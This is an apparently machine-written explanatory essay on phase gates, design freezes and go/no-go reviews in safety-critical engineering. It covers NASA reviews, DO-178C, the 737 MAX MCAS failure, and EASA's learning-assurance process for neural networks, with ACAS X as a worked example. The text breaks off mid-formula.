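# Phase gates, design freezes and go/no-go reviews in the development of safety-critical AI

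## What phase gates, design freezes and go/no-go reviews are

A phase gate is a point between two stages of a project, which the project may pass only after a recorded decision based on agreed evidence. A go/no-go review is the meeting or procedure that produces this decision. A design freeze is the moment after which engineers must justify, analyse and retest every change to the design. All three are used in safety-critical engineering, the building of systems whose failure can kill or injure people, such as aircraft, spacecraft and medical devices. AI companies and governments have more recently begun to adapt them to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time.

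### What happens at a gate

A gate needs evidence, criteria, a decision-maker and a set of possible decisions. NASA's written rules for its gates are very detailed, so they illustrate these parts well.

Two sets of criteria are set before a review: entry criteria, which a project must meet for the review to start, and exit criteria, which it must meet to pass. NASA (2023), in its systems engineering rules, calls them entrance and success criteria, and holds a review when the project meets the entrance criteria, regardless of the schedule. *Technical Reviews and Audits*, guidance from the US Defense Acquisition University, likewise bases the timing of a review on when the necessary knowledge should exist. A review held on a fixed date regardless of readiness tends to measure how far the team has got, and may come too early to settle whether the team should continue.

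A named official makes each decision and signs it. NASA's rules for managing space flight projects call this person the decision authority. For projects that carry people, carry significant radioactive material or cost more than $2 billion, it is the agency's associate administrator, and for smaller projects it is the head of the relevant directorate. An independent board takes part in most major reviews and reports its findings, but it does not make the decision. About 30 to 90 days before a review, the project manager, the board's chair and the director of the responsible NASA centre assess whether the project is ready for it. If they disagree, the decision authority settles the matter. After the review, the decision authority and the other responsible officials sign a memorandum that records the decision, any further actions, and how far the project may change its plans without further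 approval.

A go/no-go review can end in four ways: proceed, proceed with conditions, hold or stop. *NASA Program/Project Life Cycle*, a handbook chapter, describes the conditions as "liens" that the project must clear within an agreed time, and notes that a project that fails the review may be allowed to start again. Conditional approval lets a project with one small defect keep moving, but the project then starts spending money on the next stage while a known problem is still open.

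### Baselines, checks and the people who make them

Work approved at a gate usually becomes a baseline, which is a version-numbered set of requirements, design documents, code, data or model weights (the numbers that training adjusts inside an AI model). A baseline can be changed only through a formal procedure. As NASA states, a baselined product is not necessarily fully mature, and any update must go through the same approval as the original. A design freeze baselines the design as a whole. Frozen designs still change often, but each change has to go through the formal procedure.

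Engineers then verify that the product meets its written requirements, and validate that the requirements and the product serve the real need in real conditions. For example, an infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, and its requirements might include an alarm that sounds within 60 seconds if the tube kinks and the drug stops flowing. To verify the pump, engineers block the tube and time the alarm. To validate it, they find out whether 60 seconds is soon enough for the frailest patient on that drug, and whether a nurse can hear the alarm over the noise of a ward. A pump can pass every verification test and still fail validation. NASA also validates the requirements themselves, which it can do before there is any product to test.

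Both kinds of check are more useful when they are independent, meaning that the person who checks or decides did not build the thing and does not answer to the person who did. NASA, for example, gives certain engineers, safety officers and medical officers formal authority over technical matters and funds them separately from the projects they oversee, so a project manager cannot cut a critic's budget.

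The evidence often comes together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), evidence and reasoning must support each claim, so that a reader can follow the argument from test results to the conclusion. For the pump, the top claim might be that a blocked tube will not seriously harm a patient. Claims about the sensor, the alarm's timing and the nurses' response would support it, each with its own tests. The stated use includes the conditions under which the system is meant to work, which engineers call its operational design domain. The National Academies give the example of a driver-assistance system built only for motorways, in daylight and good weather. Evidence from those conditions would not justify using the system in fog.

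### Why the order matters

In safety-critical work, engineers freeze the requirements and design before anyone verifies the product against them.

Suppose the pump's makers block the tube 200 times and time the alarm. It sounds within 60 seconds in 197 trials, and the slowest alarm takes 74 seconds. If the team set a 60-second limit beforehand and required every trial to meet it, the pump has failed. The engineers must then repair the alarm or make a medical case to whoever controls the baseline that the limit was stricter than necessary. If the team set no limit until it saw the data, it can write 74 seconds into the requirements and report that the same pump passed all 200 trials.

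The second result is nearly worthless as evidence. If the limit is fixed in advance, a pump whose alarm comes late in 2 per cent of blockages has a probability of 0.98²⁰⁰, a little under 2 per cent, of getting through 200 trials without a late alarm, so a run with no late alarms is good evidence that the pump's rate is lower than that. If the limit is set after the trials to fit the slowest alarm, every pump passes, however slow it is. In a further 200 trials under the same conditions, the pump would have about a one-half chance of failing that same limit, because the slowest of all 400 alarms is as likely to fall in the second batch as in the first.

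This can happen without dishonesty, because an engineer who has just measured 74 seconds can usually find a plausible reason why 75 was always a sensible limit.

NASA tightened its own rules on this in 2023. The previous version required projects to produce verification and validation results but did not specify when to baseline the plan for producing them. Projects must now baseline the plan at the preliminary design review, before the detailed design is settled. NASA calls permission to depart from a requirement a "deviation" if it comes before the requirement is under formal control and a "waiver" if it comes after. This order of work lets projects correct requirements that turn out to be wrong, but someone must sign for the correction.

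### Where the practice came from

NASA set out phased project planning in a directive of October 1965, which divided a project into advanced studies (phase A), project definition (phase B), design (phase C), and development and operations (phase D). According to Arnold Levine's history, *Managing NASA in the Apollo Era* (1982), NASA had been phasing its work all along, and its leaders mainly wanted more uniform practice and at least one more point at which they could intervene. The offices that ran the programs agreed in principle but objected, among other things, that the directive did not distinguish the phases clearly or justify four decision points where three had served before. In practice, they continued to work as they had before the directive.

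NASA did not issue detailed guidelines until August 1968. By then the Apollo fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts, had exposed how much could stay hidden inside the organisation. James Webb, who ran NASA, did not think he knew what he was approving when he signed a project document, and he wanted a system in which "no one could bury a problem and keep it buried". NASA's *Phased Project Planning Guidelines* (1968) therefore stated that the phases were meant to give managers an adequate basis for deciding how far to commit, and warned officials against treating the phases as a checklist. Levine concludes that line officials still did not understand or use the system.

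NASA returned to the problem decades later when it revised its management rules. NASA (2013) presents "key decision points" and the named decision authority as new concepts in that revision. NASA Goddard's *7120.5D*, a digest of the revision, explains that the decision points "force a conscious decision" and that NASA added them after criticism from outside reviewers, including US Congressional auditors.

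Software's founding document on staged development is Winston Royce's *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems* (1970), which drew on nine years of work, mostly on spacecraft software. Royce diagrammed a sequence running from requirements through analysis, design and coding to testing and operation. Later readers often took the diagram as a recommendation to go through the stages once, in order, and the approach became known as the waterfall model. But Royce wrote that doing it this way "is risky and invites failure", because developers find out whether the program runs fast enough and fits in memory only when they test it at the end. If it does not, the repair can force changes to the requirements, which sends the project back to the start with an overrun of up to 100 per cent.

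Royce nonetheless thought the approach "fundamentally sound" and proposed five additions to it:

- Make a preliminary design before the detailed analysis.
- Document everything.
- If the program is the first of its kind, build it twice, with perhaps 10 months of a 30-month project going to a pilot version.
- Plan and control the testing, and give much of it to specialists who did not design the program.
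- Commit the customer formally at several points before delivery.

Royce's evidence is his own experience as an engineer, which he freely called prejudice. His paper already contains both sides of an argument that continues today, that a project needs a fixed point to fall back on and that nobody knows enough at the beginning to settle everything well.

Business did much to popularize the word "gate". *Stage-gate systems* (Cooper, 1990) presented stages and gates as a tool for managing new products. Stage-Gate, the firm that promotes the method, describes each gate as a "go/kill" decision in which senior leaders also allocate resources. Mind Tools, a management training site, lists the outcomes as go, kill, hold and recycle, where "recycle" means repeating the previous stage to gather more information. The typical criteria it gives include market attractiveness and financial reward. A commercial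 gate of this kind protects the company's money, and a product can pass it without anyone asking whether the product is safe.

### The life of a frontier model

A frontier model begins with pretraining. Over weeks or months, a program running on very many specialised chips adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions of text, code and other data. The pretrained model has broad knowledge but is awkward to use, so developers turn it into a usable product through post-training. They train it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

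Evaluation is nominally the next stage. Developers test what the model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold, but in practice they do this throughout, including on copies saved partway through training. Then comes internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use the model before or without public release. Limited access for selected customers or testers may follow, and then general release, through an app, through a paid connection for other companies' software, or as weights that anyone can download. A developer can also return a released model to post-training and issue a new version.

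A gate could stand before almost any of these steps.

| Gate placed before | Evidence on hand | What a "no" prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Plans, security arrangements, results from earlier and smaller models | The existence of the model |
| Post-training | Tests of the pretrained model | Further gains in ability, including skill at acting with tools |
| Internal deployment | Evaluations of the trained model | Use by staff and by the company's own automated systems |
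| Limited access | The same, plus experience from internal use | Use by anyone outside the company |
| General release | The same, plus reports from selected users and testers | Use by the public and, with downloadable weights, a step that nobody can reverse |

Reviewers have better evidence at the gates further down the table, but a refusal there prevents less. At an early gate, they have to rely on forecasts. By a late gate, the model exists and they have good data about it, but thieves could already steal it and the company's staff may have used it for months.

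A second difficulty is that machine-learned components are hard to specify before they are built, whereas the pump's makers could write down in advance what its alarm should do. The National Academies point out that data specify what a machine-learned component does, that the data never cover every case, and that it is unclear how to write a precise requirement for recognising a car in an image. General-purpose models are even harder to specify, because developers discover many of their abilities only after training.

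### Five views on where the gate belongs

There are five recurring views on what to do about this, and a developer or a government could combine several of them. One is to fix the design first, as aircraft makers do, by writing and freezing the requirements and tests before building and verifying the system. Many AI companies have preferred to base release on tests of whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers required safeguards. Supporters of staged release would give access to successively larger groups, with a decision between steps, because they expect real use to reveal faults that no laboratory test will find. Others want reviews before training and before internal use, because a model can do harm before release if it is stolen or deployed internally. Supporters of the fifth view want a pre-deployment review, an assessment before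 a system goes into use, with a government holding the power to refuse deployment. They argue that a company judging its own model lacks independence however carefully it designs its gates.

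## The case for fixing the design before building and testing

Aircraft makers fix the design first because the failure rates they must achieve are too low to measure by testing. For a large airliner, regulators want any failure that would probably destroy the aircraft to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No test programme can run long enough to measure such a low rate, so even a perfect test record provides only a small part of the evidence that the aircraft meets the limit.

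Software makes the problem harder. Engineers can guard against a bolt wearing out or having a flaw by adding a second bolt. Software does not wear out but fails when some combination of inputs reaches a mistake in the requirements, design or code, and a backup computer running the same program will fail at the same moment. Engineers also derive tests from the requirements, so if nobody thought of a dangerous situation when writing the requirements, nobody is likely to write a test for it.

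Safety engineers conclude that the remaining confidence has to come from a disciplined process whose records other people can check. According to the National Academies, engineers usually start by identifying the hazards, judging how likely and serious each one is, and choosing safeguards. They then write safety requirements, including how to test each safeguard, before designing the system.

The weak point in this argument is that nobody has shown what failure rate a given level of process rigour achieves. DO-178C, the main guidance for airborne software, warns against treating its levels of rigour as failure rates. Supporters instead point to aviation's safety record. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw) credits rigorous certification with keeping aviation among the safest ways to travel for decades. But airlines also have trained pilots, regular maintenance and investigations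 of every crash, and the record alone cannot show how much of that safety is due to the development process.

### How engineers develop airborne software

RTCA, a US standards body, published DO-178C in December 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issued the equivalent guidance as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not require companies to use DO-178C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises it as one acceptable way to comply with the safety regulations, but a company that uses it for this purpose must follow it in all applicable respects.

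The amount of work depends on how much harm a failure could do. Safety engineers classify the possible failures of each aircraft function by severity, and the most severe one determines the software's level. The same technology can therefore need different levels in different uses. Luettig and colleagues studied a system that automatically detects the equipment connected to an aircraft's computers, which would need level A, the strictest, if it controlled the emergency lighting, but only level D if it controlled the ordinary cabin lights.

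DO-178C sets a list of objectives for each level. One is that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. Some objectives require independence, which means only that the verifier did not produce the item, according to Ansys, an engineering software company.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
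| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew that can barely cope | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a much heavier workload for the crew, possibly injuries | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: a slightly heavier workload or some inconvenience | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

The number of objectives rises most between levels D and C. From C to A it grows by only nine, but the number needing independence grows by 25, so much of what a company pays for at level A is having a second person check the work. That person may still be a colleague who reports to the same manager. The FAA expects a company to satisfy every objective for its level, so extra testing cannot make up for a missing requirements review.

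To see the process at work, take a function that warns the crew when an aircraft is coming in to land with its wheels up. (The numbers here are invented.)

1. **Planning.** The team writes plans for development, verification, configuration management (the control of versions) and quality assurance. It also writes standards for requirements, design and code.
2. **Requirements.** The team turns what the aircraft needs into high-level software requirements. One might be that the warning sounds within one second when the aircraft is below 500 feet and any wheel is not locked down.
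3. **Design.** Designers choose the structure of the program and write low-level requirements that a programmer can code from directly. One might be to read the altitude 20 times a second and ignore any reading that differs from the previous one by more than 200 feet.
4. **Coding.** Programmers write source code that implements the low-level requirements.
5. **Integration.** The team compiles the code, loads it onto the aircraft's computer and checks that the two work together.

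Verification runs alongside all of this. Reviewers examine the requirements before designers rely on them, the design before programmers rely on it, and so on. The plans contain transition criteria, the conditions for moving from one process to the next. A typical criterion requires reviewers to approve the high-level requirements and place them under version control before design begins.

DO-178C lets different parts of a project be at different stages, provided the team knows which approved version each piece of work is based on. The team can finish coding the wheels-up warning while it is still writing requirements for another function, and it can go back when it finds a mistake. The popular picture of a single pass from requirements to testing, which Royce called risky in 1970, is therefore wrong for aviation too.

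Traceability links each requirement to its code and tests. Engineers can follow the links forwards to find requirements that nobody implemented or tested, and backwards to find code that nobody asked for. No higher requirement calls for the 200-foot rule, which a designer added because it seemed sensible. Under DO-178C, this is a derived requirement, and the team must report it to the people doing the safety assessment. One of them might notice that an aircraft approaching a cliff-top runway really does lose several hundred feet of height above the ground in an instant, and that the software would discard the correct reading.

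Engineers then run tests based on the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. At level C, the tests must reach every statement. At level B, they must also produce every outcome of every decision. At level A, engineers must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own. Code that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be in the program.

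### What the regulator inspects

For years the FAA arranged its own checks around four "stages of involvement". Its *Software Approval Guidelines* (2003), written for the previous edition, DO-178B, set out when each stage should happen and what inspectors should see.

| Review | When it happens | What inspectors look at |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Most plans and standards are complete and reviewed | The plans and standards, the safety assessment and the software level |
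| Development | At least half of the requirements, design and code data is ready | Requirements, design, source code, problem reports and the links between them |
| Verification | At least half of the verification and test data is ready | Test cases, procedures and results, the test environment and how much of the code the tests covered |
| Final certification | The final build and its verification are complete | Final results, remaining problems, the index that identifies the exact version, and a summary of the work |

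Inspections happen halfway through because inspectors need enough finished work to judge whether the team is following its plans, but they also need to catch any fault in the method before it spreads through the whole program.

Inspectors mostly work by sampling. They might pick one requirement for the aircraft and follow it through the software requirements, design, source code and compiled code to the test results. If the company hasn't shown that the software meets an objective, they record a "finding". An "observation" is only a suggested improvement, and the company can get approval without acting on it. The FAA can delegate reviews to authorised engineers outside its staff, who may work for the manufacturer.

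The FAA never required exactly four reviews, and projects could combine them or hold more. In April 2017 it removed the four stages from its instructions. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017) gives flexibility in conducting reviews as the reason. Under the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), the number of reviews, "if any", depends on matters such as the software level, the novelty of the design and the company's experience. This directs the regulator's limited staff to where the risk seems greatest, but it also means that a function that looks familiar and minor on paper may get very little outside scrutiny.

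Before a test can count towards certification, the FAA has to establish that the software under test is the approved version. Its inspectors confirm that the right files came out of the software library, that the team followed the approved instructions for building and loading them, and that the version number in the equipment matches. Otherwise, a company could freeze one version and test another without realising it.

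### From requirements to flight at NASA

NASA applies the same logic to whole spacecraft, through a longer series of reviews. At the system requirements review, the project baselines its requirements. At a later review, it baselines the architecture and divides the requirements among the parts of the system. At the preliminary design review, reviewers judge whether a first design can meet all the requirements at acceptable risk and cost. At the critical design review, the project baselines the detailed design and can then begin full-scale fabrication, assembly and testing. At the last review, the flight readiness review, reviewers examine the finished spacecraft, its baselined test results and its final certification for flight.

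The critical design review is the closest thing NASA has to a single design freeze. Before it starts, a project must have finished the earlier reviews and resolved their open actions, or at least have a timely plan for closing them. The technical team, project manager and review chair must have agreed on the success criteria. The project must also have held critical design reviews for its lower-level parts. Above all, it must have a detailed design and be able to show that the design meets every technical requirement, or hold a waiver for each one it misses. The supporting documents include manufacturing specifications, safety analyses, operating limits and a list of every single point of failure, with the reasons for accepting each one.

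There are 20 success criteria. Among other things, the board has to be satisfied that:

- the detailed design should meet its requirements with adequate margins;
- the documents defining how parts connect are mature enough to build from;
- the requirements and plans for verification and validation are complete;
- the project understands the risks to safety and has the resources to manage them;
- engineers have built and tested trial units or models as planned;
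- there is enough money, time, mass, power and memory left to finish.

These criteria rely heavily on words such as "adequate" and "mature". The infusion pump's 60-second limit was unambiguous, but two experienced engineers can disagree about whether a margin is adequate. NASA also expects projects to tailor the criteria to their size and complexity, and *Entrance and Exit Criteria*, a chapter of its software handbook, describes its lists as the maximum set. A board's independence and experience therefore matter at least as much as the wording.

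NASA's rules on unresolved items get stricter as launch approaches. At the critical design review, a project may still have values marked "to be determined", as long as it has identified them and has an acceptable plan to resolve them. By the flight readiness review, it must have resolved them all. NASA can still fly with other open items and waivers if the responsible officials have examined them and judge the remaining risk acceptable.

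After a project passes a technical review, managers decide at a key decision point whether it can continue, also weighing staffing, funding and the response to earlier problems. Because the two steps are separate, the engineers on the review board can report that a design is unsound without also having to decide whether the agency can afford to fix it.

NASA's *KDP-C How it Will Really Work*, a note for staff at the Goddard centre, explains the decision that moves a project from formulation, when it plans and makes its early design, to implementation, when it completes the design and builds. This decision follows the preliminary design review. The critical design review comes later and has no key decision point of its own, so NASA commits to a cost and schedule while the detailed design is still open. If the board finds a serious fault at that later review, fixing it can push the project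 over the budget NASA has already committed to.

### Medical devices and cars

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, uses a similar sequence with a simpler scale. Class A software cannot contribute to an injury, class B software could contribute to a minor one, and class C software could contribute to death or serious injury. The letters run in the opposite direction from aviation's, which confuses engineers who move between the two fields. A manufacturer must document the requirements for all three classes but needs a detailed design of each software unit only for class C. Manufacturers can choose their own life cycle, so a team can work in short cycles if it produces the required evidence. The standard does not cover validation of the finished device, so a pump maker must show separately that nurses can hear the alarm.

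ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, grades hazards from A to D (the most demanding). Engineers set the grade by how severe the injury could be, how often drivers meet the situation, and how easily a driver could regain control. A system that might brake hard without warning on a motorway would rate badly on all three. For grade D, the person who assesses functional safety must be independent of the development department in management, resources and authority over release. This is stricter than the independence DO-178C requires for verifiers. However, US carmakers certify their own vehicles, so no government inspector has to approve the software before it goes on sale.

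### Changing a design after the freeze

Suppose that airline pilots complain that the wheels-up warning comes too late, and the manufacturer wants it to sound at 800 feet instead of 500. Changing one number in the code takes a minute. The formal procedure takes much longer:

1. An engineer submits a change request that describes the problem and the proposed solution. Someone with authority over the baseline decides whether to take it further.
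2. The team carries out an impact analysis. Traceability links lead from the 500-foot requirement to the design, code, tests and crew manual that depend on it.
3. Safety engineers revisit the hazards. At 800 feet the warning might sound during normal approaches when crews lower the wheels late, and pilots who hear it every day may learn to ignore it.
4. Programmers make the change, and testers check the new behaviour. They also run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to find out whether the change has broken something that used to work.
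5. The responsible official approves the result as a new baseline, with a new version number and a record of what changed.

The FAA requires a company that changes previously approved software to analyse the impact of the change. The company must determine how far the change extends, what it affects and which verification to repeat, then do that verification and summarise the results for the regulator. If the company wants to use old software in a new aircraft, it must also review the software's service history and plan how to resolve any safety problems that affect the new use.

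Most of the saving from traceability comes during impact analysis, because good links let a team retest only the parts affected by a change. But the links include only the connections that somebody recorded. They would miss, for example, the connection between an altitude threshold and a pilot's habit of ignoring alarms. Safety engineers therefore need to reassess the hazards, especially when a change gives a function more power over the aircraft, because the function's worst failure may now be worse than the one that set its software level.

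### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing made this kind of change to the 737 MAX. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

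Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It acted only when the aircraft was both flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air and experiencing strong g-forces, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests showed a handling problem at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also removed the g-force condition, because low-speed flight does not produce those forces. This left MCAS dependent on a single angle-of-attack sensor, and it could act repeatedly for as long as the sensor's reading stayed high.

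Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. It kept that classification despite the larger authority. The FAA later told *The New York Times* that the revision had not triggered another safety assessment because it did not affect the most critical phase of flight, which it took to be high-speed cruise. This impact analysis sounded reasonable but was disastrous. It covered the phase of flight in which a given movement of the stabiliser does most damage, but not how the size of the movement, the single sensor and the repetition would combine.

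On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. On 10 March 2019, the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, examined the certification. It found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety and hazard assessments as MCAS changed, or identified how the changes might add to the crew's workload. It also found that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as one complete function in the documents it gave the FAA, and that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. According to the US Department of Transportation's inspector general (2020), the FAA's flight-test staff knew that MCAS had been expanded to operate at low speed, but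 key certification engineers did not, and Boeing submitted no certification documents detailing the change.

Even the original hazard assessment had a serious gap, because Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, without simulating the sensor fault that might cause that movement (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019). Such a fault also shakes the control column and sets off airspeed and altitude warnings, so the crews in the accidents faced several alarms at once. A US House of Representatives committee (2020) reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator, and found the result catastrophic.

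Defenders of fixing the design first can fairly reply that the process already included the missing step, and that Boeing and the FAA failed to carry it out properly. I find the Boeing case more troubling than this reply suggests.

 

The MCAS software met its written requirements, so checking the code against them, which is much of the work under DO-178C, offered no protection. Indonesia's accident investigators (2019) concluded that MCAS had met the certification requirements with a single sensor because of incorrect assumptions about how crews would respond. The repeated safety assessment was the safeguard that could have caught this, but its depth depended on someone first judging that the change was important.

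Boeing carried out the fuller reassessment after the crashes. The revised MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract with the control column. In November 2020, the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again, 20 months after grounding it.

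## How the fixed-design sequence is applied to trained models

An engineer can write down what a wheels-up warning should do, but nobody can write a comparable rule for finding a runway in a camera image. Engineers collect thousands of pictures, mark the runway in each, and train a neural network, which is software that passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic. A training program adjusts the network's weights until its output matches the marks. The network's behaviour then comes mostly from the pictures, so several of the checks in DO-178C no longer work.

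The training data now sets some of the requirements, and nobody has reviewed them. If every training picture shows a dry runway, the network may fail on a wet one, even though no document limits it to dry weather. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* that engineers may not be able to describe such behaviour fully by passing requirements down from the aircraft to its parts.

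Trained models are also harder to trace to requirements. In the wheels-up software, an engineer can find the line that discards a suspicious altitude reading and check which requirement it serves. An image network can have millions of weights, and most of them contribute to every answer, so no single weight implements a requirement. Measuring how much of the code the tests reached also shows very little about how thorough they were, because a typical network performs the same multiplications on every picture, and one test picture can exercise nearly all of the code.

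Training is also a loop in which the team trains a model, looks at its mistakes, changes the data or settings, and trains again. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, warn that developers can correct any single failure by adding it to the training data and retraining, while the wider class of failure remains.

### EASA's W-shaped process

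In a project that ended in 2020, EASA worked with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software, to adapt the fixed-design sequence to trained models. Engineers draw the conventional sequence as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and verification up the right. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a W, in which the team trains and verifies a model, then implements it on the aircraft's computer and verifies it again.

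EASA turned the W into detailed objectives in a concept paper, which it first published in December 2021 and expanded in March 2024. The paper is guidance, and following it does not guarantee approval. However, by 2023 EASA was already applying its earlier concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that the existing rules do not cover.

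For the runway camera, the process would go like this:

1. **Requirements for the learned part.** The team writes requirements for safety, function and security, and defines the component's operational design domain. This might cover distance, approach angle, brightness and blur from vibration. The team also writes requirements for the data, including their accuracy, origin and labelling. Experts review all of this, and the approved version becomes a baseline.
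2. **Data management.** The team collects, cleans and labels the pictures. It divides them into a training set for adjusting the weights, a validation set for comparing candidate models, and a test set for judging the chosen model. In safety-related uses, the test set must have no data point in common with the other two. The team puts all three sets, and the tools that processed them, under version control.
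3. **Learning-process design.** Before training, the team chooses the type of network, the training algorithm and the measure of error. It also fixes the acceptable levels of performance and robustness, for the same reason that the pump's makers should fix the 60-second limit before timing the alarm.
4. **Training.** The team trains candidate models and compares them on the validation set until one performs well enough. The weights are still free to change, so the team keeps a record of the training runs and shows that it can reproduce them.
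5. **Verification of the trained model.** Engineers run the chosen model on the test set. They also try sensor noise, fog, inputs from outside the domain and deliberately misleading images. A failure sends the team back to the data or the learning design, and it may then need a new test set, because it has used the old one to guide its changes. If the model passes, the team records a final description of it.
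6. **Implementation on the target hardware.** Engineers freeze the model by turning its weights into constants and removing the parts that only training needs. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, which may use less precise numbers. If the conversion alters the model's behaviour, the change goes back through the learning process.
7. **Verification of the implemented model.** The team repeats the tests on the converted model and explains any differences. It then tests the component on the target computer, together with the real sensors.
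8. **Independent check of data and learning.** Reviewers confirm that the data sets meet their requirements, that the test set covers the whole domain, and that the earlier verification was complete. They can start early but cannot finish until the model works on the target computer.

NASA baselines a spacecraft's detailed design before full-scale fabrication begins. Developers cannot do the same with a model's weights, because the weights do not exist until training produces them. Under the W-shaped process, they therefore fix the training procedure and acceptance criteria before training, and the weights afterwards. This preserves the most important part of the conventional order, that nobody chooses the acceptance criteria after seeing the results, but developers cannot review the detailed design before building it.

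The final check has to be selective because the number of combinations of conditions grows quickly. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that recognises 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, which makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. EASA asks for tests that cover all pairs of domain parameters, and the example has only 1,107 pairs of values. A team could cover every pair without testing a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning.

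### A worked example: compressing a collision-avoidance table

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) advises pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. Its designers calculated the best advice for a huge number of possible encounters and stored it in tables. The tables are hard to fit on computers certified for aircraft, and a neural network can approximate them in far less memory. Training such a network is close to an ideal case for the W-shaped process, because the tables already contain the right answers.

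Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, applied EASA's early steps to PYCASX, a research system of this kind. Their operating conditions for the whole system include these:

| Condition | Limits |
|---|---|
| Altitude | 10,000 to 66,000 feet |
| Airspeed of each aircraft | 0 to 600 knots |
| Climb or descent | Up to 5,000 feet per minute |
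| Density of other aircraft | Up to 0.06 per square nautical mile |
| Range of the radio signals that report position | At least 20 nautical miles |
| Weather | No adverse conditions |

Engineers can check these numbers against each other before collecting any data. Two aircraft flying straight at each other, each at 600 knots, close at 20 nautical miles per minute, so a 20-mile radio range may give only 60 seconds' warning. If another requirement called for advice 90 seconds ahead, the team would find the contradiction at this stage.

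The team then narrows these conditions to the information the network needs. Werner and colleagues use separate networks for vertical and horizontal advice. The vertical network needs the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, but not their absolute altitudes. The largest difference that matters depends on the vertical speeds and on how far ahead the system looks. If it looks 40 seconds ahead, two aircraft approaching each other vertically at 5,000 feet per minute each can start about 6,670 feet apart and still meet within that time. The data therefore need to cover differences up to that size, with the other aircraft either above or below.

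The best-known training and verification results come from an earlier set of networks for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues, 2017) covers 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine time values. Each network takes in five numbers describing the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, passes them through six layers of 50 units, and scores each of five possible advisories. Each has 13,305 weights and biases, or about 600,000 across all 45 networks. At four bytes each, these fill roughly 2.4 megabytes, compared with about two gigabytes for the table the networks replaced.

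Engineers can compare the networks with every entry in the table, but aircraft also fly at positions between the entries, and no finite list of tests covers them all. Katz and colleagues used a mathematical proof instead. Each unit in these networks either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once the solver fixes which units do which, the network reduces to a linear formula, and the solver can work out whether any input in a given range makes the network break a rule. With 300 units there are up to 2³⁰⁰ such patterns, so the solver splits the problem into cases only where it has to.

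For 42 of the networks, the solver proved that "no alert" is never the preferred advice when both aircraft are flying fast and the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching. A network should also never rate "no alert" as the worst option when the intruder is distant and much slower, but the solver found violations of this rule in 35 of the 36 networks it checked.

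That failed rule applied to aircraft flying at 1,145 feet per second (about 680 knots) or more. Under Werner and colleagues' 600-knot limit, a manufacturer could treat the violations as outside the domain. But the limit protects people only if something keeps the aircraft from exceeding it or switches the system off when the aircraft does. EASA therefore expects the requirements to include monitoring of the domain while the system is in use.

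Werner and colleagues describe a "Safety Net" for correcting the errors that remain inside the domain. It combines the networks with small lookup tables, which can supply the correct advice wherever a network would get it wrong, so the system loses no information from the original. The more errors the networks make, the more memory the tables need. If the networks were wrong on 1 per cent of a two-gigabyte table, the corrections alone would need at least 20 megabytes, more than eight times as much as the networks.

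Werner and colleagues state that their framework meets only some of EASA's objectives and cannot support a complete assurance case. So even in this favourable example, the published work covers only parts of the W.

### Objectives that engineers cannot fully check

A sceptic can build much of the case against the W-shaped process from EASA's own text. EASA asks applicants for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", meaning a guaranteed limit on how much worse a model will perform in service than it did in development. One standard formula puts the gap below

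√((d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N)

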